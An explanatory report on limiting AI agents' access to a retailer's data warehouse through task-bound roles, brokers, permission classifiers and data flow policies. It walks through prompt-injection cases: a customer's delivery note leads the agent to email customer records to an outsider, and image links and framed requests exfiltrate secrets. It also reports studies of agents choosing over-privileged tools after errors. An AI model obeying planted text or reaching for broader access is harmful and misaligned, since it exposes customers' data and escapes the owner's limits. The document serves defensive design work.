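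This is still usually an improvement. The broker doesn't use a language model to read customers' replies, so an instruction planted in one can't take it over directly. The retailer can run the broker on a separate server that few employees can reach, and only has to guard one credential instead of one for every agent. But a break-in at the broker would be much worse than one at any single agent.

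A broker that the retailer builds itself could have fewer privileges. Administrators can let it create users and roles without making it an account administrator, and can let it grant only read access to the 150 approved tables. A 2026 change to Snowflake helps a little, because deleting some roles now requires only ownership of the role instead of a broad privilege for managing grants. A thief with this broker's credential could read the 150 tables but couldn't delete them or open payroll. The thief could still get around the row policy by changing `analyst_regions`, which the broker must be able to write to.

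The broker's credential also needs protection. HashiCorp's *Announcing the Snowflake Secrets Engine* acknowledges that such credentials are often long-lived and never change. Vault can replace its own password with one that nobody else knows. But when HashiCorp prepared for the end of passwords in 2025, Vault could not yet replace its own key pair, so administrators had to do it by hand. Snowflake Labs' *vault-plugin-database-snowflake* (2026), a community version of the plugin, avoids the stored secret by letting Vault log in through workload identity federation, though its test instructions still call for an account administrator.

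If the broker stops working, no new task can start, but Ana can wait an hour for her answer about returns. If engineers gave the agent a permanent account for outages, they would bring back the credential the broker was supposed to replace, and the agent would probably keep using it after the broker recovered.

### Delay, clutter and users who no longer exist

Setting up access for Ana's question takes 12 statements, and cleaning up takes four. If each takes a quarter of a second, she waits three seconds before the agent can start, which she will hardly notice in a 15-minute task. She may notice the wait if every follow-up question needs a new role. The delay is longer on BigQuery because a new permission takes about two minutes to spread across Google's systems, so the agent's first queries could fail even though the broker has granted everything correctly.

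The retailer's 50 tasks a week create 50 users and 50 roles, or 5,200 objects a year, which Snowflake should handle easily. A company with 10,000 tasks a day would create and delete 20,000 objects daily, and if cleanup failed, the leftover roles would soon make the ones people use hard to find. Each task's role has only a few grants, so deleting it should avoid the timeouts that Snowflake warns can occur when `DROP ROLE` has to revoke thousands or millions of them.

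Temporary users make investigations harder. The usernames in HashiCorp's examples consist of the template's name, a random string and a timestamp, so someone who finds one in the query log six months later can't link it to Ana from the name alone. In Exasol, the list of sessions shows an empty value in place of a deleted user's name. Snowflake keeps more information, and its `GRANTS_TO_ROLES` view can show which tables a role was able to read.

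The broker's log has to provide the link to Ana, because Snowflake asks customers not to put personal data in the names or comments of most objects. A task number is therefore a better label than `task_for_ana`. The retailer should store the log where the broker can add entries but not change them, so that someone who breaks into the broker can't edit existing entries.

Tools that detect unusual behaviour also need the log. They typically compare a user's activity with that user's history, and `AGENT_8841` has no history because it was created for one task. If the tool groups tasks by the person who requested them, it can detect when Ana's agent starts requesting tables it never needed before.

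### Handing over the credential or running the query

Vault gives the agent's software a private key, which the software uses to connect directly to Snowflake. The key can therefore leak like any other credential. In one of Snowflake Labs' examples, the key has an eight-hour lease, and the user saves it to a temporary file before connecting. If the model can run Python on the same machine, it could open that file.

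Other brokers keep the credential. They add it to the agent's request, forward the request, and return only the result to the agent. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested one such product, Corvic Security Vault, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. All five researchers work for its maker, Corvic AI.

The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026 with code inside the product's sandbox. The code could use a connection to GitHub in one experiment and to a public database of economic statistics in the other. The researchers decided the right result for each of 16 checks beforehand, and all 16 came out as predicted. The code successfully called GitHub without ever having the token. It found no token in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 common locations for credential files or in its own outgoing requests. To test whether the vault would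 attach the token to requests for the wrong address, the code also contacted three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and the vault did not attach the token to those requests.

The connection to the statistics database failed, however, because the vault put the key in the request's header and the service expected it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but Kenney and colleagues reported the failure as a reminder that a broker can store a credential safely and still use it wrongly.

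Sixteen hand-picked checks of a company's own product are weak evidence. The researchers didn't test a database connection or check what happens when a website redirects a request. Still, the results make it plausible that an agent can use a credential without being able to read it, which is the main claim made for this kind of broker.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault. They used their own judgement to rate each threat's likelihood and impact from one to five, then multiplied the two ratings. The risk from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The risk from hidden instructions fell from 25 to 12, because an attacker can still make the agent send harmful requests through the vault. The risk from a connection with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15. If the vault's credential gives access to 400 tables, the agent can query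 all 400 without seeing the credential.

| | Broker hands over the key | Broker runs the query |
|---|---|---|
| Key can leak from the agent's software | Yes | No |
| Broker can check each query | No | Yes |
| How the broker ends access | Asks the database to end the session | Refuses new queries, cancels running ones and closes its connection |
| If the broker fails during a task | Task can continue | Task stops |
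| Data passes through the broker | No | Yes |
| Planted instruction can query the task's tables | Yes | Yes |

The retailer can combine a broker that runs the queries with a task-bound role. The broker would create `task_8841` and `agent_8841` as before, but it would keep the private key and submit the agent's SQL to Snowflake on the agent's behalf. An agent that followed a planted instruction could then access only four tables, and it would have no key to leak. Every request and result would pass through the broker, which could slow down a company with thousands of agents but should be manageable for 50 tasks a week.

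## Deciding which data a task needs

The role `task_8841` covers four tables because the agent's software requested four. If it had requested all 35 tables that Ana's agent may use, the broker would have granted them, because they all pass its checks. A person or program therefore has to decide what data each task needs before the broker creates a role.

An *over-grant* gives the agent a table the task doesn't need, which exposes more data to an attacker who plants instructions for the agent. An *under-grant* withholds a table the task does need, so the user gets no answer, or a wrong one if the agent answers from the tables it has. A system can avoid every under-grant by granting everything, or every over-grant by granting nothing, so a low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

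| Way of choosing | What the choice depends on | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | The kind of task | Reports that repeat |
| Proposed query | Tables named in the agent's SQL | Questions that one query can answer |
| Classifier | The wording of the request | Many varied questions |
| Widening on request | What the agent finds as it works | Exploratory analysis |
| A person's approval | A request on a screen | Rare, sensitive requests |

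### Templates and proposed queries

With templates, an administrator lists the tables for each kind of task in advance, and software picks a list. This suits the nightly stock report, but Ana's questions vary more. A template for questions about returns might contain 12 tables, eight more than she needs this time, and still lack the one she wants next week. But templates limit an attacker who influences the choice to lists that somebody has already reviewed.

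The software could instead derive the tables from a query. The agent receives descriptions of the tables but no rows, and writes the SQL it needs to run. An ordinary program then extracts the table names and sends them to the broker. The query that groups Ana's returns by category and month names four tables, so the grant would contain exactly those four. The program also has to look inside views and functions, which can read tables that the query doesn't name.

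This method identifies the data a query uses, which may differ from the data needed to answer the question. If the agent writes a query on the payroll table, the program will list that table whether or not the question requires it. The method protects against a planted reply only if the agent writes its query before reading any replies. Tests by Liu and colleagues showed that one query is seldom enough, and each new query could require a new grant.

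*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes starting from the user's own words, which means software has to work out which permissions those words imply. For example, someone who asks an agent to transfer a quarter of a bank balance has authorised only that transfer, but no fixed permission could express the amount in advance.

### A classifier for permissions

A classifier, a model that assigns labels to text, can label a user's request with the permissions it needs. Noyan (2026) tested this approach in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 tasks that a language model had written for six departments of an invented company. Each task's label listed the fewest permissions it needed, from a set of 15 that included reading a database, sending external email and making web requests. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and held out 100 for testing.

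Even with 15 permissions, it wasn't always obvious which ones a task needed. In Noyan's earlier paper on the dataset, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), the language model's full list of permissions matched a human's on 68.3% of 60 sampled tasks. Agreement rose to 85.0% after a review of the disagreements.

The classifier gives each permission a confidence score, and the system grants the permission if the score passes a threshold. Riskier permissions have higher thresholds. The permission must also fall within a fixed limit for each department, much like a privilege ceiling.

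Noyan measured the benefit by giving each of the 15 permissions a risk weight of 1, 2 or 3. The weights add up to 31, which is the exposure of an agent that always holds every permission. A method's score is the share of that total it removes, averaged over the 100 test tasks.

| Method | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks lacking something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department limits | 27.9% | 2% |
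| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

Department limits remove little because each department does many kinds of tasks. The classifier removes three times as much, but more than a fifth of tasks then lack a permission they need. At the retailer, that would be 11 or 12 of the 50 weekly tasks.

Noyan acknowledges that the score is flawed because it gives credit for every permission removed, including those a task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. Adding the department limits raised the score by 0.2 points entirely because two tasks lost a permission they required.

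Based on the published averages, even a perfect classifier would score at most about 86%. The tested classifier left an average weight of 4.89 out of 31 per task, of which only 0.53 was unnecessary, so the tasks needed at least 4.36 on average. Its 84% score is close to the 86% limit, but that result mainly reflects how few of the 15 permissions a typical task needs. The 23% is a better guide to whether the system would work in an office.

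Noyan compared the trained classifier, a small model that a company could run on its own server, with Claude Haiku 4.5 prompted with six examples. At the same thresholds, the classifier granted unneeded permissions on 23% of tasks and withheld needed ones on 21%. Haiku granted too much on 42% of tasks and too little on 11%. Raising every threshold to 0.8 reduced the classifier's excess permissions but left 27% of tasks without all the permissions they needed.

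Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for using the system to block tasks in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90. No configuration met both. The closest one replaced the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of what to allow. Its precision was 0.940, but 18% of tasks still lacked a permission they needed.

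Better thresholds may not be enough, because a model can grant too much and too little access at the same time. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) both describe AuthBench, a benchmark in which frontier models left out permissions that tasks needed while granting others that weren't needed. For Ana's question, a model could grant access to the payroll table but leave out the stores table.

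### One permission for a whole database is too coarse

The permission to read a database was one of 15 in Noyan's test, but it accounted for 25% of the classifier's over-grants. Its share rose to 34% when over-grants were weighted by risk, because it belongs to the highest risk group.

In a data warehouse, the permission is too broad even when the classifier chooses correctly. Ana's question requires reading a database, so a perfect classifier would grant that permission, and the agent could then read every table it covers. Noyan's categories don't distinguish data about returned shoes from data about salaries. The 84.4% result is therefore little evidence of whether a classifier could narrow access from the retailer's 400 tables to four.

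Noyan suggests splitting the permission by the sensitivity of the data. The retailer would want a finer split, by individual table, but 500 training examples would be very few for 400 labels. A language model that compares the request with a description of each table seems more practical. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that work roughly this way, choosing a token's permissions by how closely the permissions' meaning matches the task. The work discussed here includes no error rates for this method on a warehouse with hundreds of tables, so the retailer would have to measure its own.

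### Rules against risky pairs of permissions

Reading data and sending email are much more dangerous together than apart. Noyan wrote three rules against such pairs of permissions:

- An agent that can read a database may not make web requests.
- An agent that can read a database may not send external email.
- An agent that can read uploaded files may not make web requests.

The first two rules exempt departments whose written duties include the combination, such as finance staff who send figures to auditors. When the classifier was working, the rules never removed anything, because the classifier never granted a prohibited pair. Without the exemptions, the rules were triggered by seven of the 100 test tasks, six times wrongly. The share of tasks lacking a permission rose from 23% to 28%.

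Noyan then calculated what would happen if an attacker bypassed the classifier, leaving only the department limits and the rules. In three departments, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the remaining weight and blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks; in the other three, they removed nothing. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both permissions in a pair and lost one only because their department's limit included both.

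Noyan concludes that software should apply such rules while the agent works, blocking the second permission only after the agent has used the first. At the retailer, an agent could read the returns table or email a supplier, but could not email a supplier after reading the table. Noyan has not tested this version.

### Starting narrow and widening on request

If a fifth of tasks start without something they need, the agent must be able to request more access. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a design for coding agents in which each task begins with a few files and a list of further access the agent may request. The agent can't add to the list, and any additional access ends when the step that needed it is finished. Ana's agent could start with its four tables and a list of, say, eight related ones, including deliveries and promotions.

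Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose charging the agent for extra access. The agent holds a small *baseline* at all times and can request anything within an *envelope* set by its owner. Each extra permission is a lease that expires, and while it lasts, it uses up a budget that refills slowly:

cost per minute = closeness factor × Σ (power × repeat surcharge)

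In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The repeat surcharge rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The closeness factor depends on how many parts of a prohibited combination the session has: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send data out. The factor is 1.5 for one part and 3 for two, and the system always refuses a request that would add the third. The session keeps its label for each part after the access ends, because the model still has the text in its context.

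Suppose the retailer used the paper's settings, with a budget of 600 units and no tables in the baseline. Once the agent has read customers' replies and sensitive data, each table uses 3 units a minute before any surcharge, so holding four tables for 15 minutes uses 180 units. The system grants a request only if the budget could cover the new total rate for ten minutes. A full budget covers 60 units a minute for that long, so the agent could hold at most 20 tables at once. An agent following a planted instruction couldn't email anything to an outsider or open all 35 tables at once.

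In the paper's example, an attacker tells a coding agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent opens eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The prohibited combination, not the budget, stops it from publishing them. This is a short simulation with settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the mechanism visible, so it isn't evidence that the scheme works. They also point out that data can leak in seconds, much faster than any budget runs out.

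### Do agents choose more power than they need?

The proposal relies partly on agents preferring cheaper options when they can see the prices. As evidence that agents currently choose badly, Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios.

The finding comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each scenario gave a model one task and six invented tools, any of which could complete it. Three had ordinary privileges, and three had broader access or skipped safety checks. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection. The researchers counted every case in which the model used one of the more powerful tools before trying all three ordinary ones.

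Small open models did worst, with Qwen3-8B at 64.9%. On the database scenarios, Qwen3-8B reached 66.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 1.2%. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool too early in 53 of the 544 scenarios. It did so on the first call in only five of them, after one error in 13, and after two errors in 35.

The phrase "chose over-privileged tools" therefore mostly describes what models do after something fails. In a follow-up, two Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 6% to 8% of scenarios when nothing went wrong. The retailer should still expect failures, because one occurs whenever it grants an agent too little access. An agent that has just received a permission error may try any broader tool it can find, so the retailer shouldn't make one available.

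In that follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues also tested whether labeling tools by privilege helps. They reran the scenarios on eight models with a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". Qwen3.5-397B improved the most, with its rate of premature use of powerful tools falling from 38.4% to 19.1%. But most of the models still used a powerful tool after all the ordinary ones had failed. Qwen3.5-397B completed 18.8% of tasks without any powerful tool when there were no labels and 21.5% with them. Adding an instruction to prefer low privileges and retry after errors raised this to 51.1%.

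Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only about 20% of tasks under the standard prompt because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then stopped. Ana would find that safe but not very useful. None of these tests enforced a budget, so the main part of the elastic proposal remains untested.

### What people approve

A person could check each request for more access and catch what the software missed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. The study connects this with *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading frequent requests. The high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, since most of those requests may have been reasonable. In the study's own survey, 47.7% of respondents believed they read requests carefully, and 20.6%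 approved them by default.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It analyses 290 reports of file trouble involving agents, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

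Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people judge whether an agent's action goes beyond their request. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group decided on every action and approved these seven 40% of the time. In another group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest, including all seven, to the participants, who approved the seven 46% of the time.

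A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. The gap between this group and the others is uncertain, partly because Yan recruited some of its members separately. Even the most careful group let through two in five unnecessary actions. Fatigue can hardly explain that, since the session lasted about 11 minutes including the questionnaires. The unnecessary actions looked helpful, and so would a request from Ana's agent for one more table.

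A model could screen the requests, but it would make mistakes too. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped.

Approval works better when people see few requests and each one is clear. Parkinson and colleagues suggest combining related requests, so that the owner in their example sees one request for access to 22 private repositories during a simple summary task, which immediately looks odd. They also suggest that the system write the explanation from facts it holds itself, because an attacker may control the agent's account of why it needs access. At the retailer, the broker could show Ana the message, "This task is about returns. The agent is now requesting access to supplier contracts."

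Small requests also need a limit on their total. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports tests of an attack that split a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. The attack succeeded every time until the sum was limited, and then it always failed. An agent that requests harmless-looking tables one at a time needs the same kind of limit, such as a maximum of 12 tables per task.

The approver may also have to choose between grants when neither is clearly smaller. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of reading information about a BigQuery project, for which either of two permissions is enough. One covers 286 operations across 10 Google services, including some that write data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. Among tasks generated from Google's and Microsoft's published permission tables, Xu found no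 single smallest grant for 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office services. At the retailer, the choice might be between four detailed tables and one management report that also contains profit margins. Xu recommends showing the approver both options in such cases.

### When an attacker writes part of the task

The main objection to choosing access from a task description is that an attacker may be able to influence the description. Ana might paste a customer's email into her question, or software might create tasks automatically from support tickets. An agent that has already read a planted reply might write the description for a second agent. Noyan accepts that the classifier will "faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". All 600 of Noyan's tasks were legitimate, so the results don't measure how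 often this would happen.

The usual advice is to fix the scope of the agent's access before it reads any untrusted data, and to limit that scope to what the user may access. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a design that follows the first half of this advice. A planner writes down all the steps before any tool returns outside data. Another component then carries them out, with access only to the tool for the current step. A planted instruction can't add a step, but it can still corrupt the data that passes between steps.

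A fixed plan isn't enough for a data warehouse. A step such as "query the returns data" doesn't specify the SQL, so a planted reply could still change which tables the next query reads. The broker also has to fix which tables the agent can read, by creating the role before the agent sees any rows.

The table shows how far this protects the retailer, assuming a broker that is able to grant all 400 tables.

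| How the retailer sets the scope | Reach of text planted in the returns table | Reach of text planted in the task description |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start, no cap | 4 tables | 400 tables |
| Fixed at the start, capped by Ana's rights and the AI ceiling | 4 tables | 35 tables |
| Same cap, but the agent can widen its access automatically | 35 tables | 35 tables |

Fixing the scope early protects against the customer's planted reply but not against a poisoned description. The cap keeps a poisoned description from giving the agent access to the payroll table, but it still allows 35 tables, almost nine times as many as Ana needs. The cap helps much less when the head of data is asking, because that person's agent may read all 150 approved tables. Automatically widening the scope later removes the benefit of fixing it early.

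Follow-up questions create a similar opening, because after the first answer the chat may contain text from customers' replies. If Ana then asks about the southern stores, the software that chooses the scope should receive only the words she typed and the list of tables already in use. Without the rest of the conversation, it will sometimes misunderstand her, so it will grant too little access more often.

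*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that each action should pass two checks: whether the person delegated it, and whether the text that prompted it was authorized to do so. A customer's reply should not be able to trigger a request for supplier contracts, even if Ana is allowed to request them. It is hard to tell which text made a model act, so the retailer would need a cruder rule that no request for more tables is granted automatically once the agent has read anything written by outsiders.

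### Exploratory analysis

That rule is awkward for exploratory work. If Ana asks why returns rose, the agent may find that most of the increase came from one supplier's shoes, and then need to check the deliveries table and data on an October promotion. Nobody could have listed those tables at the start.

Part of the exploration doesn't require any rows, because the agent is only looking for the right tables and columns. It could do much of this using a catalogue of names and descriptions for the 35 tables it may use. Before reading any data, the agent would choose its tables from the catalogue and list others it might need. It would therefore make many of its requests earlier, before any planted reply could influence them.

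The agent could also divide the work among other agents. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent had to decide whether satellite images justified a reported boundary change. It gave the images, the survey measurements and the legal documents each to a separate agent. After training, the main agent gave these agents fewer tools and files than before, and they still completed the task. This is only one example, but the retailer could divide Ana's question the same way, with one agent for customers' replies and another for the sales tables.

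For a long session, the retailer might grant access to more tables and remove the other things an attack needs. Ana's agent could read 12 tables for two hours, with the customers' replies masked and no email tool. That would be 24 table-hours of access, compared with one for an ordinary question. If five of the week's 50 tasks were sessions like this, the total would be 45 × 1 + 5 × 24 = 165 table-hours, about 1/400 of the shared account's 67,200.

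The broker's log would then show which of the 12 tables the agent used. Parkinson and colleagues propose using such records to adjust the starting access. They would have the owner approve any addition, because a frequent need for a permission doesn't prove that holding it permanently is safe. For example, an administrator can add the deliveries table to the template if the agent requests it in most sessions about returns, and remove the promotions table if no such session has used it in three months.

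## What narrow, short-lived access leaves exposed

Even if the broker gives each task access to exactly the tables it needs and deletes the role afterwards, the agent can still send data from those tables to an outsider or keep the data after its access ends. It can also run a permitted query that returns a wrong answer to Ana or runs up a large bill for the retailer.

### A leak in which every grant is correct

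Ana asks her agent which northern customers returned the most items last month, and tells it to email the list to the store managers. The task needs the tables for customers, returns, order lines and stores, so the broker creates `task_8842` with read access to those four. The agent also has an email tool.

The customers table includes delivery notes, which customers write themselves. One customer has written that anyone who reports on customers must register the report by sending the full customer records to an audit address, which is really the customer's own. The agent mistakes this for company procedure. It queries the table again, emails every customer's name and home address to the one who wrote the note, and then sends Ana's list to the store managers as she asked.

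| Control | Why it did not stop the leak |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent only read from the database |
| Access as Ana | Ana may read all four tables |
| Privilege ceiling | Administrators had approved all four for AI |
| Task-bound role | The task needed all four |
| 20-minute limit | The email left within seconds |
| Broker that keeps the key | The agent needed the rows, not the key |
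| Scope fixed before the agent reads any rows | The agent requested no new tables |

Masking the delivery notes would have kept the instruction out of the model's context, but an agent that investigates late deliveries has to read those notes. A rule against sending email after reading customer data would have blocked both the leak and Ana's report. Checking the recipient would have blocked only the leak, because the audit address doesn't belong to a store manager.

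Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tested this kind of leak with an agent for a fictional bank. They planted instructions for the agent to email out personal data it had already read during its task. The attack worked about 20% of the time on 16 tasks and 15% on a set of 48. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of cases when the instructions didn't mention a password, and in none when a password was the only data requested. These models are old, but they leaked the kind of data found in a customer list.

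The success of planted text depends heavily on its wording. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave GPT-4o a secret and a web page written to extract it. The model resisted ten openly worded kinds of attack, but when the page described the secret as a signature that the output had to include, GPT-4o sent it out in every trial. Paraphrases of that page had success rates from 0% to 100%, and an attacker who tried three had about a 96% chance of success. The ChatGPT product resisted all 48 valid attempts with similar pages, though Rahman and Kim could not determine why.

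### Checking where the data goes

The retailer could give its email tool an *allow-list*, a fixed list of permitted destinations, containing only staff addresses. In Rahman and Kim's tests, an allow-list stopped the leaks however the attacker worded the request, because it checks a message's destination rather than its content. Filters that searched the outgoing text for the secret failed when the model encoded it in a form they couldn't decode.

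An allow-list also blocks legitimate email to a new supplier, and it doesn't stop the agent from sending a store manager data that the manager shouldn't have. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a finer check, in which code outside the model tracks which records the agent has read and compares them with the destination before a message goes out. The agent could then write to a supplier about shelf sizes, but once it had read customer records, it could write only to staff for the rest of that session.

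Data can also leak by routes other than email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes leaks through images in a chatbot's answer. The model writes an image link whose web address contains the stolen data. When the chat window tries to display the image, it sends that address, including the data, to the attacker's server. The retailer's chat window should therefore not load external images, and the sandbox that runs the agent's Python should have only the connections it needs.

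### Keeping query results away from the model

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They apply it to an agent that answers questions using SQL databases. The model writes the SQL query and the Python code that analyses the results and draws a chart. Ordinary software runs both and shows the user the output. No model reads the rows, so instructions planted in the database cannot influence what the agent does.

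The drawback is that the agent can't judge whether the data answers the question. If the stores table records the northern region as `N` and the agent filters for `North`, Ana gets an empty chart and the agent doesn't try again.

The model writes new SQL for every question in this design, so *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*'s objection to predefined queries applies less here. The loss of feedback is a more serious problem.

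Another pattern suits customers' replies. A separate model reads each reply and must return one reason from a fixed list, such as "too small" or "damaged". Software rejects any other output and counts the reasons. The most harm a planted reply can then cause is that it is counted under the wrong reason. The retailer pays for one model call per reply, and complaints missing from the list may go unnoticed.

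Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested defences on 60 tasks that require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. The agent also has to follow some harmless instructions it meets on the way, such as a request to log in before paying. With GPT-4o, four defences that restrict what the agent can do gave these results:

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
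|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 38% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that look unnecessary at the start | 8% | 4% |
| Progent | Updates rules on tool use during the task | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Plans ahead, but can approve changes | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Writes the whole program before seeing any data | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Tool Filter often removed tools that the agent later needed, the same under-granting problem that narrow database roles have. These problems did not show up in AgentDojo, an older benchmark, because only 6 of its 97 tasks required a change of plan. A fixed plan should work for the retailer's weekly returns chart but not when Ana asks why returns rose.

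### Data flow control

*Data flow control* lets the agent write any query, and restricts which data may contribute to the result. It relies on *provenance*, the record of which input rows produced each output row. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* suggests giving every table a `sanitized` column. The value is false for text that users or agents have written, until some check has cleared it. For the returns table, the policy would be:

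```sql
POLICY OVER returns
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

This removes any result row that depends on an uncleared row. Ana's original question counts returns by category, so one uncleared reply among thousands of returns would remove the whole category from her answer, even though a count can't contain an instruction. The retailer would have to move the replies to a separate table and apply the policy there.

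Storing full provenance can slow a query more than 10,000-fold, according to *Agentic Data Environments* (2026). Summers and Wu avoid this in *Data Flow Control* (2026) by rewriting each query so that the check runs as part of it. In tests on five database engines, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server, this caused almost no slowdown on average. The tests did not include Snowflake, BigQuery or Databricks. The method also doesn't yet cover recursive queries, some kinds of negation, or the window functions that analysts use for running totals.

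These policies still apply only inside the database, and Ana's customer list leaked through an email. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, extend the idea to everything an agent does. Their software treats each tool call as a row that the agent wants to add to a table, and checks where the values came from. Adapting one of their examples, the retailer could write:

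```sql
SOURCE REQUIRED StoreManagers M
SINK SendEmailInput E
CONSTRAINT E.recipient = M.email
ON FAIL RETRY('Email this report to store managers only')
```

`SINK` names the action to check, and `SOURCE REQUIRED` names the table that the recipient must come from. If the agent tries to email the audit address, the software blocks the email and returns the message. The agent can then carry on with Ana's report.

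On AgentDyn, with the open model Qwen3 235B, this approach completed 61% of tasks and let no attack succeed. The explanation made a large difference:

| Response to a blocked action | Change in tasks completed, compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| End the task | −36.2 points |
| Report a policy violation without details | −10.5 points |
| Explain the rule and suggest safe sources | +6.5 points |

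The checker in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* returns only a single word, because an explanation could reveal something about the protected records. The retailer can explain because a message about store managers reveals very little.

Across four benchmarks, Summers and colleagues reduced attack success rates from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. The weak point is the policies, some of which blocked safe actions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of them, one set per task, from a few examples that the researchers had corrected by hand. On AgentDyn, the same document sometimes contained both needed information and planted instructions, so the software had to use a language model to check for instructions, and that model can make mistakes. The AgentDyn tests also used only one well-known attack.

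### What several narrow tasks reveal together

One of Ana's tasks might list the staff at each store, and another might report each store's monthly wage bill. Each result is harmless alone, but if a store has only one employee, the two together reveal that person's salary, even though neither task's role covered both tables.

A data flow policy can forbid a query from joining two tables even when the user may read each of them. But the system that Summers and Wu built checks one query at a time, so an agent could read the tables in separate queries and match the rows in Python or in its context. DataLawyer, an older system, allows policies that refer to earlier queries, but Summers and Wu report that it makes every query take more than twice as long.

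*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* treats sequences of queries as an open research problem and suggests starting with limits for which no later query can undo a violation. Software can therefore act on a violation immediately.

Temporary usernames make these combinations harder to notice. Nine tasks with four tables each could cover all 35 tables open to Ana's agent. Those tables form 595 pairs, far more than an administrator is likely to review. The retailer could list the few pairs that involve pay or home addresses, and have the broker refuse one table of a pair if Ana's agent has recently used the other. The retailer could also start each task without the agent's notes from earlier ones, though Ana could still combine answers from separate tasks herself.

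### Data that outlives the role

When the broker deletes `task_8842`, the agent's 20 minutes of access end, but the customer records remain in Ana's chat history, which can stay on a server for years. Copies may also sit in debugging logs, in the agent's saved notes and with the company that runs the model.

Shared memory can expose data to people who aren't allowed to query it. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) describes a finance department whose agent uses customers' incomes to identify 12,400 high-value customers, then saves the list. The marketing department isn't allowed to see incomes, but its agent can still retrieve the list because the list contains only customer IDs and nobody has marked it as sensitive.

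Their solution is to save each result with its *lineage*, a record of the tables, columns and filters that produced it. The memory returns a saved result only if the requester has permission for every sensitive column involved:

sensitive columns used ⊆ columns the requester may read

Sangaraju and Vissa measured leakage between departments of 18.8% to 25.5% without this check. With it, leakage fell to zero and agents could still reuse about 82% of what they had reused before. The design prevents leakage if the lineage is complete. When the researchers deleted parts of the lineage, leaks disappeared only once 75% to 90% of it was present, depending on the database. Their tool for extracting lineage from SQL can miss lineage in views and stored procedures. The check also fails if somebody has already turned income into a "customer score" and the lineage begins with the score.

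Agents that work together leave more copies of the data. Sangaraju and Vissa cite AgentLeak, a benchmark in which messages between agents leaked sensitive data 68.8% of the time, compared with 27.2% for final answers. A retailer that inspected only the final answers Ana sees would miss many of these leaks.

The simplest remedy is to store less data. The agent could save the SQL instead of the rows and run it again under Ana's current permissions when she needs the answer. That uses more computing power, and the figures may have changed in the meantime. The retailer would also need a deletion date for chats and logs, and a contract that sets a deletion date for the model company's copies.

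### Wrong answers and large bills

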